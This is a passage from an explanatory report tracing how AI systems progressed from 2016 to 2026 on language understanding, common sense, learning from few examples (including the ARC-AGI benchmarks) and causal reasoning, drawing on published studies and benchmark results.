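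Russell's own tests of machine reading were harder than school science. One was to read a chemistry textbook and then pass an exam. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American pupils take for college credit. Nobody had given GPT-4 the "knowledge structures" that Russell thought a reasoning program would need. His other test was to judge how likely Congress was, in 1973, to impeach Nixon. This no longer works on an ordinary language model, because its training text includes what happened next.

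Scaling achieved the language understanding that Russell's 2019 list named as missing. The transformer dated from 2017 and BERT from 2018, and developers then applied much more data and computing power to the same approach. It is less clear whether scaling alone would have been enough for the lists of 2016 and early 2018, because a researcher told only to use a bigger computer might not have thought of training one transformer on general text and reusing it for every task.

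### The octopus

While models were passing these tests, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone could not produce understanding. They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Text contains form but not speakers' intentions, so they concluded that a model trained only on text has nothing from which to learn that relation.

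Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It copes with small talk. Then A asks how to build a coconut catapult, or how to fend off an attacking bear with only some sticks. The octopus has never encountered coconuts, bears or sticks, and they thought it would fail.

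The argument's first claim is that a system trained on form will fail noticeably when asked about an unfamiliar situation. Guerzhoy's *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) describes this failure as a necessary part of the original argument. The second claim is that the system's words would mean nothing to it even if it never failed. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) gives a stronger version of the story for this claim, in which A never notices the switch.

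The first claim has held up badly. Language models now give sensible advice about coconut catapults and bears, although early ones did not. Part of the reason is that the octopus had far less to learn from. It overheard only two people, who would rarely explain to each other what a stick is, whereas a language model has read people explaining almost everything to children, foreigners and customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, similarly accepts that a simple test reveals that the octopus lacks some crucial information. It argues that other training data might supply that information, so the test does not show that no model of this type can understand.

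*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) shows mathematically that the answer also depends on the language. It considers a learner that sees text containing assertions, such as lines in a computer program stating that two expressions are equal. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 3" does, the learner can use the assertions to work out which expressions mean the same thing. If values can depend on context, as with "she" or "here", there are languages for which no algorithm can do this. English is closer to the second kind. But the negative result is about getting every case right in the hardest languages, which people don't manage either, so it does not rule out a model that is right about most ordinary sentences.

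Replies to the second claim question what it takes for a word to refer to something. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus example is most convincing if only causal contact with the world, such as seeing a coconut, can connect a representation to it. The alternative is that representations can refer to things when the relations among them match the relations among those things. For example, you can tell which country an unlabelled railway map shows by comparing it with real networks, provided the network is irregular enough. Similarly, text places orange between red and yellow, and this pattern might match colours as people see them. A small pattern matches too many things to identify one, since any three objects in a row look like three stations on a line. The reply therefore works better for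 a model that has learned millions of relations than for one that has learned a few.

Some evidence suggests that the patterns match. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word or a picture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites results in which researchers mapped language-model embeddings onto vision-model embeddings and could then find the right visual concept from the text representation alone. This shows that text carries much of the structure of what people see, but not that a model with no map to pictures refers to anything, so someone who holds Bender and Koller's second claim can accept the result.

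Only the first claim matters for forecasting what AI will be able to do. If a system gives good advice about the bear every time, A survives whether or not the words mean anything to the system.

### Winograd schemas

Common sense was harder to test than reading, because a test has to use knowledge that nobody would bother to write down. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque suggested testing it with pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small," it refers to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after an example that Terry Winograd had published in 1972.

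The pairs make shortcuts harder to use. A program that always picks the most recent noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 percent. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" doesn't qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who produced most of them, wrote about three an hour, and the standard collection never reached 300.

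*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the history of the test. At its only contest, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from books and other published text, and the best scored 58 percent. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge that covered the published examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. In 2018 the first system to beat chance on the original collection of problems reached 57.1 percent, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Vid Kocijan raised the score to 72.5 percent in May 2019 with a pretrained language model. By November another team had reached 90.1 percent, close to the human score of about 95 percent.

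That team had trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande, its own set of about 44,000 similar problems. Crowd workers wrote the problems, and a program removed those solvable by simple word association. The best model scored 79 percent on WinoGrande in 2019, and people scored 94 percent. GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent in 2023. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of the problems flawed because the crowd workers often broke Levesque's rules, so it is hard to know what the remaining gap between GPT-4 and people means.

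They also doubt that the original victory shows common sense. Word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, which points to the roof because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Some of the sentences had probably leaked into the training text. Scoring the sentences separately instead of in pairs was also lenient. A program that solves 60 percent of the pairs, and gives the same answer to both sentences in each of the rest, gets 80 percent of the sentences right. When other researchers corrected for such problems, the scores of existing models fell considerably. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for it.

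Several people had predicted this, including Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote to Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that he was right. Success on the schemas did not establish common sense, as he predicted, but he also expected engineers to succeed with tricks for "this very narrow type" of problem, and the method that succeeded was general. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 88 percent on the original collection without being trained for the task, although schema sentences that leaked into its training data may have helped a little. The same model could also translate and write stories.

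### The object on the table

By 2022 the main question had shifted from whether language models could pick up some common sense to whether text contained enough of it. In January of that year LeCun gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, because it was too obvious to write down, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it from text.

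When people asked GPT-4 the same question the following year, it answered that the object would normally move with the table but might slide or fall if the push was sudden. It also mentioned friction. This answer is more complete than LeCun's own account. The object moves with the table as long as the table's acceleration stays below μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, and starts to slide above that limit. With μ = 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared.

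One answer to this question is weak evidence, because people had already discussed the example online. But LeCun's claim was about all text, and there are good reasons to doubt it. People rarely write down obvious facts, such as that objects on a table move when the table does, but they often write about the consequences and exceptions. They describe coffee that spilled when someone bumped a desk, or advise clearing the shelves before moving a bookcase. Such passages are easier to predict for a model that has learned the general rule.

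A model can also answer Marcus's 2018 question about making a salad out of a polyester shirt, even if nobody has written about such a salad, by combining what it has learned about salads and about polyester. Current models do this without difficulty.

### Everyday questions that caught models out

Davis had worked on common sense since the 1980s. He told Quanta Magazine (2020) that, in general, language understanding, vision and planning were all impossible without it. Two years later he and his co-authors still counted it among AI's major unsolved problems, citing language models that gave nonsensical answers and vision systems that interpreted scenes in geometrically impossible ways. Choi (2022), a leading researcher in the field, thought common sense would require rethinking some of machine learning's most basic assumptions.

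Davis, who had collected 157 common-sense benchmarks by the time of the paper on Winograd schemas, also criticized such tests in a survey published in 2023. He argued that many contained poor questions and that together they left large parts of common sense untested, so nobody could reliably measure how much of it a machine had. Bad questions can make a model seem to have more or less common sense than it does. But the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that when systems beat people on a test, researchers usually conclude that the test was flawed. If they do this every time, no result can count as success.

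Another approach is to look for questions that people find easy and the best models get wrong. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions released in 2024, includes one about how many whole ice cubes are in a frying pan after three minutes if someone drops in a few each minute while an egg is frying. The answer is none, because the ice melts, though the question seems to call for an average. In late 2024 the best model got about 42 percent of the questions right, against 84 percent for a small group of people. A year later Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 76 percent. Developers have released considerably stronger models since, so that eight-point gap is no guide to the gap at the end of 2026.

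The models would have answered correctly if asked directly whether ice melts in a hot pan, but they failed because the wording suggested a different kind of problem. A question that spread online in February 2026 worked in the same way. It asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several leading models recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. This is McCarthy's qualification problem again, since the question doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash.

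Language models have failed some social questions by not committing to an inference they could make. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on tests of understanding others. GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognising false beliefs and hints, but did badly at recognising a faux pas. In a typical story, a visitor tells a friend that her curtains are horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't say. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the visitor knew or didn't know, it answered correctly.

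Models had more serious trouble with physical events on video. In June 2025 researchers at Meta published IntPhys 2, which pairs videos of possible events with videos of impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen or passing through something solid. Most of the models they tested did no better than chance at telling the two apart, while people were nearly always right. Lake's group had listed this ability in 2016 as one that babies have within months of birth. Any language model of 2025 could state that solid objects do not pass through each other, but the models that failed the test could not apply that principle to video.

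The three meanings of common sense from the start of the report have therefore fared differently. Models now answer everyday questions in words about as well as people do, mostly because of scaling. Whether they do it with an internal model of the everyday world is still in dispute. They also continued to give occasional absurd answers at least into 2026. How much these errors matter depends on the job, because a person who asks about the car wash will notice the mistake when they set out, while a program that books the appointment may not notice it.

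## 2016 to 2026: learning from few examples

Language models learned common sense from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Several of the lists had included the problem that networks need far more data than people do.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* made the case with handwriting and a video game. The standard collection for training a network to read digits has 6,000 images of each digit. A person who has seen one character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, divide it into strokes, and invent other characters that suit the same alphabet. Lake's test of these skills, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. In its best-known task, the solver sees one drawing of a character and must find the same character among 20 that another person drew. In 2015 people got 4.5 percent wrong, and a standard deep network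 got 13.5 percent wrong. A program by Lake and two colleagues that represented characters as pen strokes got 3.3 percent wrong.

The video game was Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's network played it for 924 hours and scored less than 10 percent of what a professional player scored after about two hours of practice. A later version reached 83 percent of the professional's score, but after its first two hours it was below 3.5 percent, not much better than random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by just a little, while the network would have needed retraining.

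Lake and Baroni added a language test called SCAN in 2017. A network learns to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When the test commands were a random sample, networks got more than 99 percent right. When they were trained on commands that took up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best network got 20.8 percent right. In another version, the networks saw "jump" only by itself but saw other verbs in many combinations. They then got almost every command like "jump twice" wrong, although a person who understands "walk twice" only has to learn "jump" to understand "jump twice".

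### Learning to learn

In meta-learning, researchers train a network directly for learning-to-learn, one of the six ingredients that Lake's group listed. With Omniglot, each round of training uses five characters. The network gets one labelled drawing of each and has to choose the right label for another drawing. The training program then adjusts the weights and starts another round with five different characters. Because the labels change every round, memorising characters doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to compare drawings. After training, it can do the same task with a new alphabet without any change to its weights.

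By 2019 some networks trained this way made fewer mistakes than people at matching characters, though they had practised on more alphabets than Lake's original test allowed. Lake and his colleagues pointed out that progress on drawing and inventing characters had been much slower, and that people can do all of these tasks after seeing the same single example.

GPT-3 acquired a broader form of this ability in 2020, although nobody had arranged its training in rounds. Ordinary text contains many small tasks, such as glossaries, quizzes and tables, in which the earlier entries show how to complete the next one. A model that predicts text well has to pick up such patterns as it reads. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Here is a prompt of this kind:

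> The waiter remembered our names: blicket
> We waited an hour for cold soup: dax
> Best pasta I have ever had: blicket
> My fork was dirty and nobody cared:

A current model continues with "dax". Nothing in its training connects that word with bad restaurants, so the connection must come from the prompt. Three examples are enough because the model had already learned during training what people dislike in a restaurant.

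OpenAI tested GPT-3 on tasks that were unlikely to appear in its training text. One was to recover a word with punctuation and spaces inserted between its letters. GPT-3 got 8 percent right with only an instruction, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with up to 100 examples. But it got less than 1 percent right when reading words spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

Researchers disagreed about whether this counts as learning. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in such prompts with random ones, and the models' accuracy hardly fell. The examples seemed mainly to help the models identify which familiar task to do. The next year Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". Small models' answers mostly stayed the same, but the largest models' answers changed to match the swapped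 labels. Models can therefore learn something from a prompt even when it contradicts their training, if they are large enough.

### A possible mechanism

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that in-context learning depends largely on "induction heads". These are a type of attention head, a part of a transformer that copies information from earlier text. If a story introduces a character called Ottoline Brack and later mentions "Ottoline" again, an induction head locates the earlier mention and makes the model more likely to predict "Brack" next.

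1. When the network first reads "Brack", a head in an early layer records there that the previous word was "Ottoline".
2. When the network reaches the second "Ottoline", a head in a later layer looks for a place where the previous word was "Ottoline".
3. It finds "Brack" and raises the probability that "Brack" comes next.

The procedure works even for names that were not in the network's training data. If the second head also matches words with similar meanings, it could complete the restaurant prompt too, because a dirty fork resembles cold soup and "dax" followed the soup.

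Olsson's team found that induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when models suddenly got better at using earlier text. Removing these heads from small models destroyed much of that ability. The evidence for large models was mostly that the two changes happened together. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that other heads, which represent the task as a whole, matter more when a large model learns from examples in a prompt. Some of those heads had started out as induction heads, so induction heads may be a step towards the mechanism that large models use.

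### The sequel to SCAN

In 2023 Lake and Baroni showed that a standard transformer could recombine words as people do, with the right training. Each round of training used a small invented language that gave the words new meanings. In one round, the network might be shown that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "dax fep" three red circles, and then have to work out "wif fep". After about 100,000 such languages, the network did about as well on a new one as people, who got roughly 80 percent right, and it made similar kinds of mistakes.

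The same method almost eliminated SCAN's errors with newly learned words, but the network still failed on commands longer than those it had practised. A Google team had already largely overcome that problem in 2022 with a descendant of GPT-3. They gave the model only 14 examples showing how to split a long command into shorter ones and translate those in order, and it got more than 99 percent of the long commands right.

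These results count against one of Marcus's main complaints, that networks need built-in symbols to recombine familiar parts. They don't show that networks recombine parts reliably on their own, because in both cases people chose what to train the network on or how to divide up the problem.

### Data before the task and data for the task

The lists mostly treated two needs for data as a single gap: the amount used in a system's first training, and the number of examples the trained system then needs for a new task. In-context learning reduced the number of examples to a handful, while the amount of training data grew enormously. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

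The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from 100 million words or fewer. The first winner scored about as well on a grammar test as a Llama 2 model that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. However, most of that year's entries did little better than guessing on a test of everyday knowledge. The organisers also found that entries trained with more computing power tended to score higher, partly because models can train on the same text many times. The number of words a child encounters seems to be enough for a model to learn most of grammar, but so far not enough for it to learn everyday knowledge.

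Children get that knowledge from more than words. LeCun argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes deliver 20 megabytes a second, that comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so the comparison probably understates how efficiently children learn.

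AI has bypassed the problem of learning from few examples. Developers do the initial training once, and every user then gets a model that needs few examples. This works as long as someone has recorded enough data about the subject or similar ones.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought that ignoring the first quantity made AI look more intelligent than it was. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In simplified form, each task that a system masters contributes

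generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed ten times as much knowledge and experience in total, that system scores a tenth as high. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet designed a test that tries to hold some of them fixed.

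Each puzzle in the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape and turn it red. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, and the puzzles rely on knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

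GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and the winner of a 2020 contest, a conventional search program, solved about 20 percent. Larger language models did only slightly better than GPT-3. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5 percent at a cost of about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher, and its cost was only about $12 a puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel. Language models that don't reason first were still doing poorly in March 2026, so making models like GPT-3 bigger was not enough to do well on this test.

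CompressARC, a much smaller system, used almost no prior data. It trains a new network from scratch on each puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description that accounts for the puzzle. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, CompressARC solved between 20 and 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1, but only about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from March 2025.

The winners of the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24 percent after training their system on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25 percent. The contest keeps its test puzzles secret and doesn't let programs use the internet. Without the contest's limits on computing, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It had also solved 98.5 percent of ARC-AGI-1.

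### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to Frostbite. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize counts the actions the solver takes on each level and compares that count with those of people who were new to the game. A score of 100 percent means completing every level at least as efficiently as they did.

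The best model scored 0.51 percent at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 games that two leading models played that spring and found that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By July the best score was 7.78 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of the problem turned out to be memory. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning, condensing it when it grew too long, and completed all six levels of a game in which no model had got past the first. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the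 program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the published games from 13 to 95 percent, with a second try at games where it had done badly. The model's weights were the same, so it could already learn the games if the surrounding software helped it use what it had seen.

Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning kept and at its highest effort setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, enough to pay people to play more than a thousand games at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers.

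Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with its reasoning kept, but 70.3 percent in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent. Smaller models were far behind. For example, ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small as solving 82 percent of ARC-AGI-2 but scoring under 3 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

But small models can do much better with the right support. For the 2026 contest, Frieder compressed an open model to run on a single graphics card (*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, 2026). The model kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code, and scored 75.56 percent without training any weights on the test games. All its learning took place in its context and files, so the result doesn't show whether a model can also keep such lessons in its weights.

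On games like these, the best models now need no more experience than people do. The complaint about Frostbite was that AI needed more. The games are simpler than most real work because their rules are fixed and nothing happens by chance. The scores also count only a model's actions in the game, whereas Chollet's formula would include the relevant part of its training. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

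## 2018 to 2026: cause and effect

Most neural networks of 2018 learned from data that someone else had collected, so they could not find out what an action does by trying it, as a player of ARC-AGI-3 can. Both Marcus and Lake's group had listed cause and effect as a weakness of deep learning. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) went further and argued that no amount of data collected this way could fix this weakness. He sorted questions into three levels.

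- Association, written P(y|x), is how likely y is when one observes x. For example, a shop's records may show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
- Intervention, P(y|do(x)), is how likely y is if someone makes x happen. What will sales be if the shop doubles its price?
- A counterfactual, P(y_x|x′, y′), is how likely y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. What would Joe earn if he had finished college, given that he left after two years and given what he earns now?

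In general, answering a question requires information from the same level as the question or a higher one. Sales records are not enough to answer the question about the price if, for example, the shop has raised prices only when demand was high.

Experiments answer questions about interventions, but not all counterfactual ones. Suppose researchers give a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and 50 recover in each group. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in the half who would have recovered. A patient who recovered on the drug would have recovered without it in the first case, but not in the second. The trial gives the same result in both cases, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it.

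### Two treatments for kidney stones

In one study, 350 patients with kidney stones had open surgery (treatment A) and 350 had a less invasive procedure (treatment B). The table shows how many treatments succeeded.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

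Treatment A did better on both small and large stones but worse overall, because doctors used it for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat.

The bottom row correctly answers a question about association. If all you know about a patient is that they had treatment B, the chance that it worked is 83 percent. To decide what the next patient should have, you need the adjustment formula

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, z) P(z)

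where x is the treatment, y is success and the sum runs over the stone sizes z. The formula weights the success rate for each size by how common that size is among all 700 patients, not just among those who had the treatment. Small stones make up 51 percent and large ones 49 percent, so

- treatment A: 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83
- treatment B: 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

The two overall figures have changed places, and A is the better treatment.

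This calculation assumes that stone size affected the choice of treatment and not the other way round, which the table doesn't show. It also assumes that nothing else affected both the choice and the outcome. Suppose instead that the doctors had assigned treatments at random, and that the rows showed whether each patient had low or high blood pressure a week later. The numbers could be the same, but treatment A would be raising blood pressure, and this would be one of the ways it did harm. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide that harm, so the bottom row would be right and B would be better. Pearl points out that in a case like the original one, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions behind the formula.

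### Which systems the argument covers

A network trained only on records like these, without further assumptions, generally cannot determine which treatment is better. It can still predict outcomes well as long as doctors keep choosing treatments in the same way. If a hospital starts giving everyone treatment B, a network that has learned only from treatments and outcomes will keep predicting 83 percent success, while the real rate falls to 78 percent. Adding more records of the same kind or using a larger network won't help.

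The argument does not apply to a system that acts and sees the results. If a program assigns treatments by tossing a coin, each treatment gets about the same share of large stones, so comparing the overall success rates gives the right answer. Pearl acknowledged this in 2018, writing that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things and that AI planners learn them by carrying out actions.

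It does not cover a system trained on text about experiments either. The sentence "Surgeons used A for the difficult cases, and once you allow for that, A works better" reports the effect of an intervention. A network that learns to predict such sentences still learns only associations between words, but some of those words state causes.

In an interview after the release of GPT-4, published in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl said he had had to "reconsider my proof" because he had not considered that the training text might itself contain causal information. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen at a captain's signal would be alive if the first rifleman had held his fire. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the second would still have killed him. The example comes from a popular book that Pearl and Mackenzie published in 2018,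 so it may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

He still thought ChatGPT had no causal model and would have to start from scratch on a problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculation. He put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths" because he thought a program could learn which of two chess moves wins more often but could infer nothing about a third it hadn't tried. This seems too strict, since AlphaZero regularly finds good moves in positions it hasn't encountered before. However, it starts with the rules, which amount to a causal model of the board.

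In 2018 Pearl concluded that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". His mathematics was right, but he also assumed in his forecast that machines would keep learning from data that contained no causal information. Language models had no built-in causal model, but their training text contained centuries of people's conclusions about causes.

### Causal parrots

A critic can reply that a system which repeats other people's conclusions doesn't understand them. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) gave the example of altitude and temperature. A scientist can work out from measurements that higher altitude causes lower temperatures, while a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. They conjectured that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the fact was in their training data and repeating it reduced the training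 error. They admitted that this would be extremely difficult to prove, since someone would have to trace the text behind each answer.

The best-known early result fits their description. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are sets of real measurements, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations, and the task is to say which of the two causes the other. Statistical methods work from the measurements, but Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of the variables instead. *CausalEval* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 got 81 percent right and GPT-4 got 96 percent. The better of two statistical methods listed in *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) got 83 percent. But names like "altitude" and "temperature" are enough for most people to answer correctly, and the pairs had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.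 The test also includes only pairs in which one variable causes the other. According to the same survey, other researchers found that ChatGPT was good at recognising causal pairs but bad at recognising pairs with no causal link.

Knowledge of this kind is useful wherever it comes from. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, 2024) reports that people judged GPT-4's causal diagrams slightly more accurate than experts' diagrams, and far more accurate than diagrams that algorithms had learned from data alone. People also get most of their causal knowledge from others. For example, few people who know that smoking causes cancer have seen the data.

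For forecasting, the objection matters only if parrots fail on questions whose answers nobody has written down. Some of Zečević and colleagues' results suggest that by 2023 models did not always fail on them. The researchers asked questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", some of them about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six invented cases right, while GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 could not have read what a Quab causes, so it must have applied a general pattern to new words. A comment in *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong discussion of Pearl's interview, offers the explanation that by imitating text, ChatGPT picks up how people make decisions as well as what they know.

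### Questions without familiar facts

Corr2Cause, a test by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, labels its variables with letters, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Each question states which variables are correlated and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim must be true. Suppose A and C are each correlated with B but independent of each other. If there are no hidden causes, B must be an effect of both, as when rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn. Now suppose A and C are correlated but become independent once B is known. A may cause B and B cause C, the chain may run the other way, or B may cause both, so "A causes B" could be true but doesn't have to be. As the first case shows, passive data can sometimes reveal causes, given a few assumptions, so Pearl's limit has exceptions.

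About 85 percent of the claims in Corr2Cause are false, so a model can get 85 percent right by always answering no. Researchers instead use the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's yes answers that are correct with the share of the true claims that it finds. Always answering no scores 0. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) lists the original results, in which GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 and random guessing scored 20. RoBERTa scored 95 after training on similar questions, but only 55 on reworded versions. GPT-3, after similar training, fell from 86 to 47 when the variables were renamed.

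In May 2025 *Structured Thinking Matters* concluded from such results that larger models and generic training were not enough. Two months later Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 66 without any training on the test. Its score rose to 84 when they gave it the task in four stages. It was almost perfect at finding which variables were directly linked and which were common effects, and it made most of its errors in the last stage, when it had to judge the claim. In both versions the researchers told it which algorithm to use, so the test did not show whether it would have chosen a suitable method.

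Jin and colleagues' other test, CLadder, covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program generates each item, which consists of a short story, a statement of what causes what in it, some probabilities and a yes-or-no question. Clarke, Karn and colleagues used the same program to generate 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). GPT-3.5 got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4 got 71 percent, and GPT-5.5 got 94.7 percent when it reasoned before answering.

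They then showed that these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, got 86.8 percent right using features such as the length of the question and which of two numbers was larger. Many questions about the effect of a treatment give the success rate without it, then with it, so comparing the first two numbers is enough to answer them. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and the statement of what causes what, five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models still got 61 to 71 percent right. GPT-5.2 always got one question right, but almost always got it wrong when "hard-working" was changed to "working".

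Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the test in their training data, but some of their figures are hard to explain that way. GPT-5.5 got 81 percent right when it answered immediately and 95 percent when it reasoned first, although spotting a memorised pattern should take little reasoning. The deletions are also weaker evidence than they look, because one type of question has the same correct answer whatever the numbers are. GPT-5.5 did equally well on older CLadder questions that used nonsense words or contradicted common sense, so it was not relying only on facts about the world.

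Language models did worse on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals. Every language model that Clarke and colleagues had not trained on CLadder scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79 percent. They asked the leading models for one-word answers, but even those that could reason first did no better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, which is odd because they were released more than three years apart. The prompt or the questions may be part of the cause, but until someone explains the result, it counts against the view that models have mastered counterfactuals.

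People agree less about the right answers when the question is what caused a particular event. Suppose two guards are chasing a thief, and the second stops running when the first makes the arrest. The first guard caused the arrest, though it would have happened anyway. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 25 abstract cases, some of this type, and told them not to show their reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 fully right and o3-mini only 2. The answer key followed one philosophical definition of a cause, which some philosophers might reject.

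*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies all the information needed to answer its questions. A patient asking about kidney stones might give only the overall success rates of two treatments. A good adviser would first ask how the doctors had chosen between the treatments, and CLadder does not test whether a model would do the same.

### What a robust agent must know

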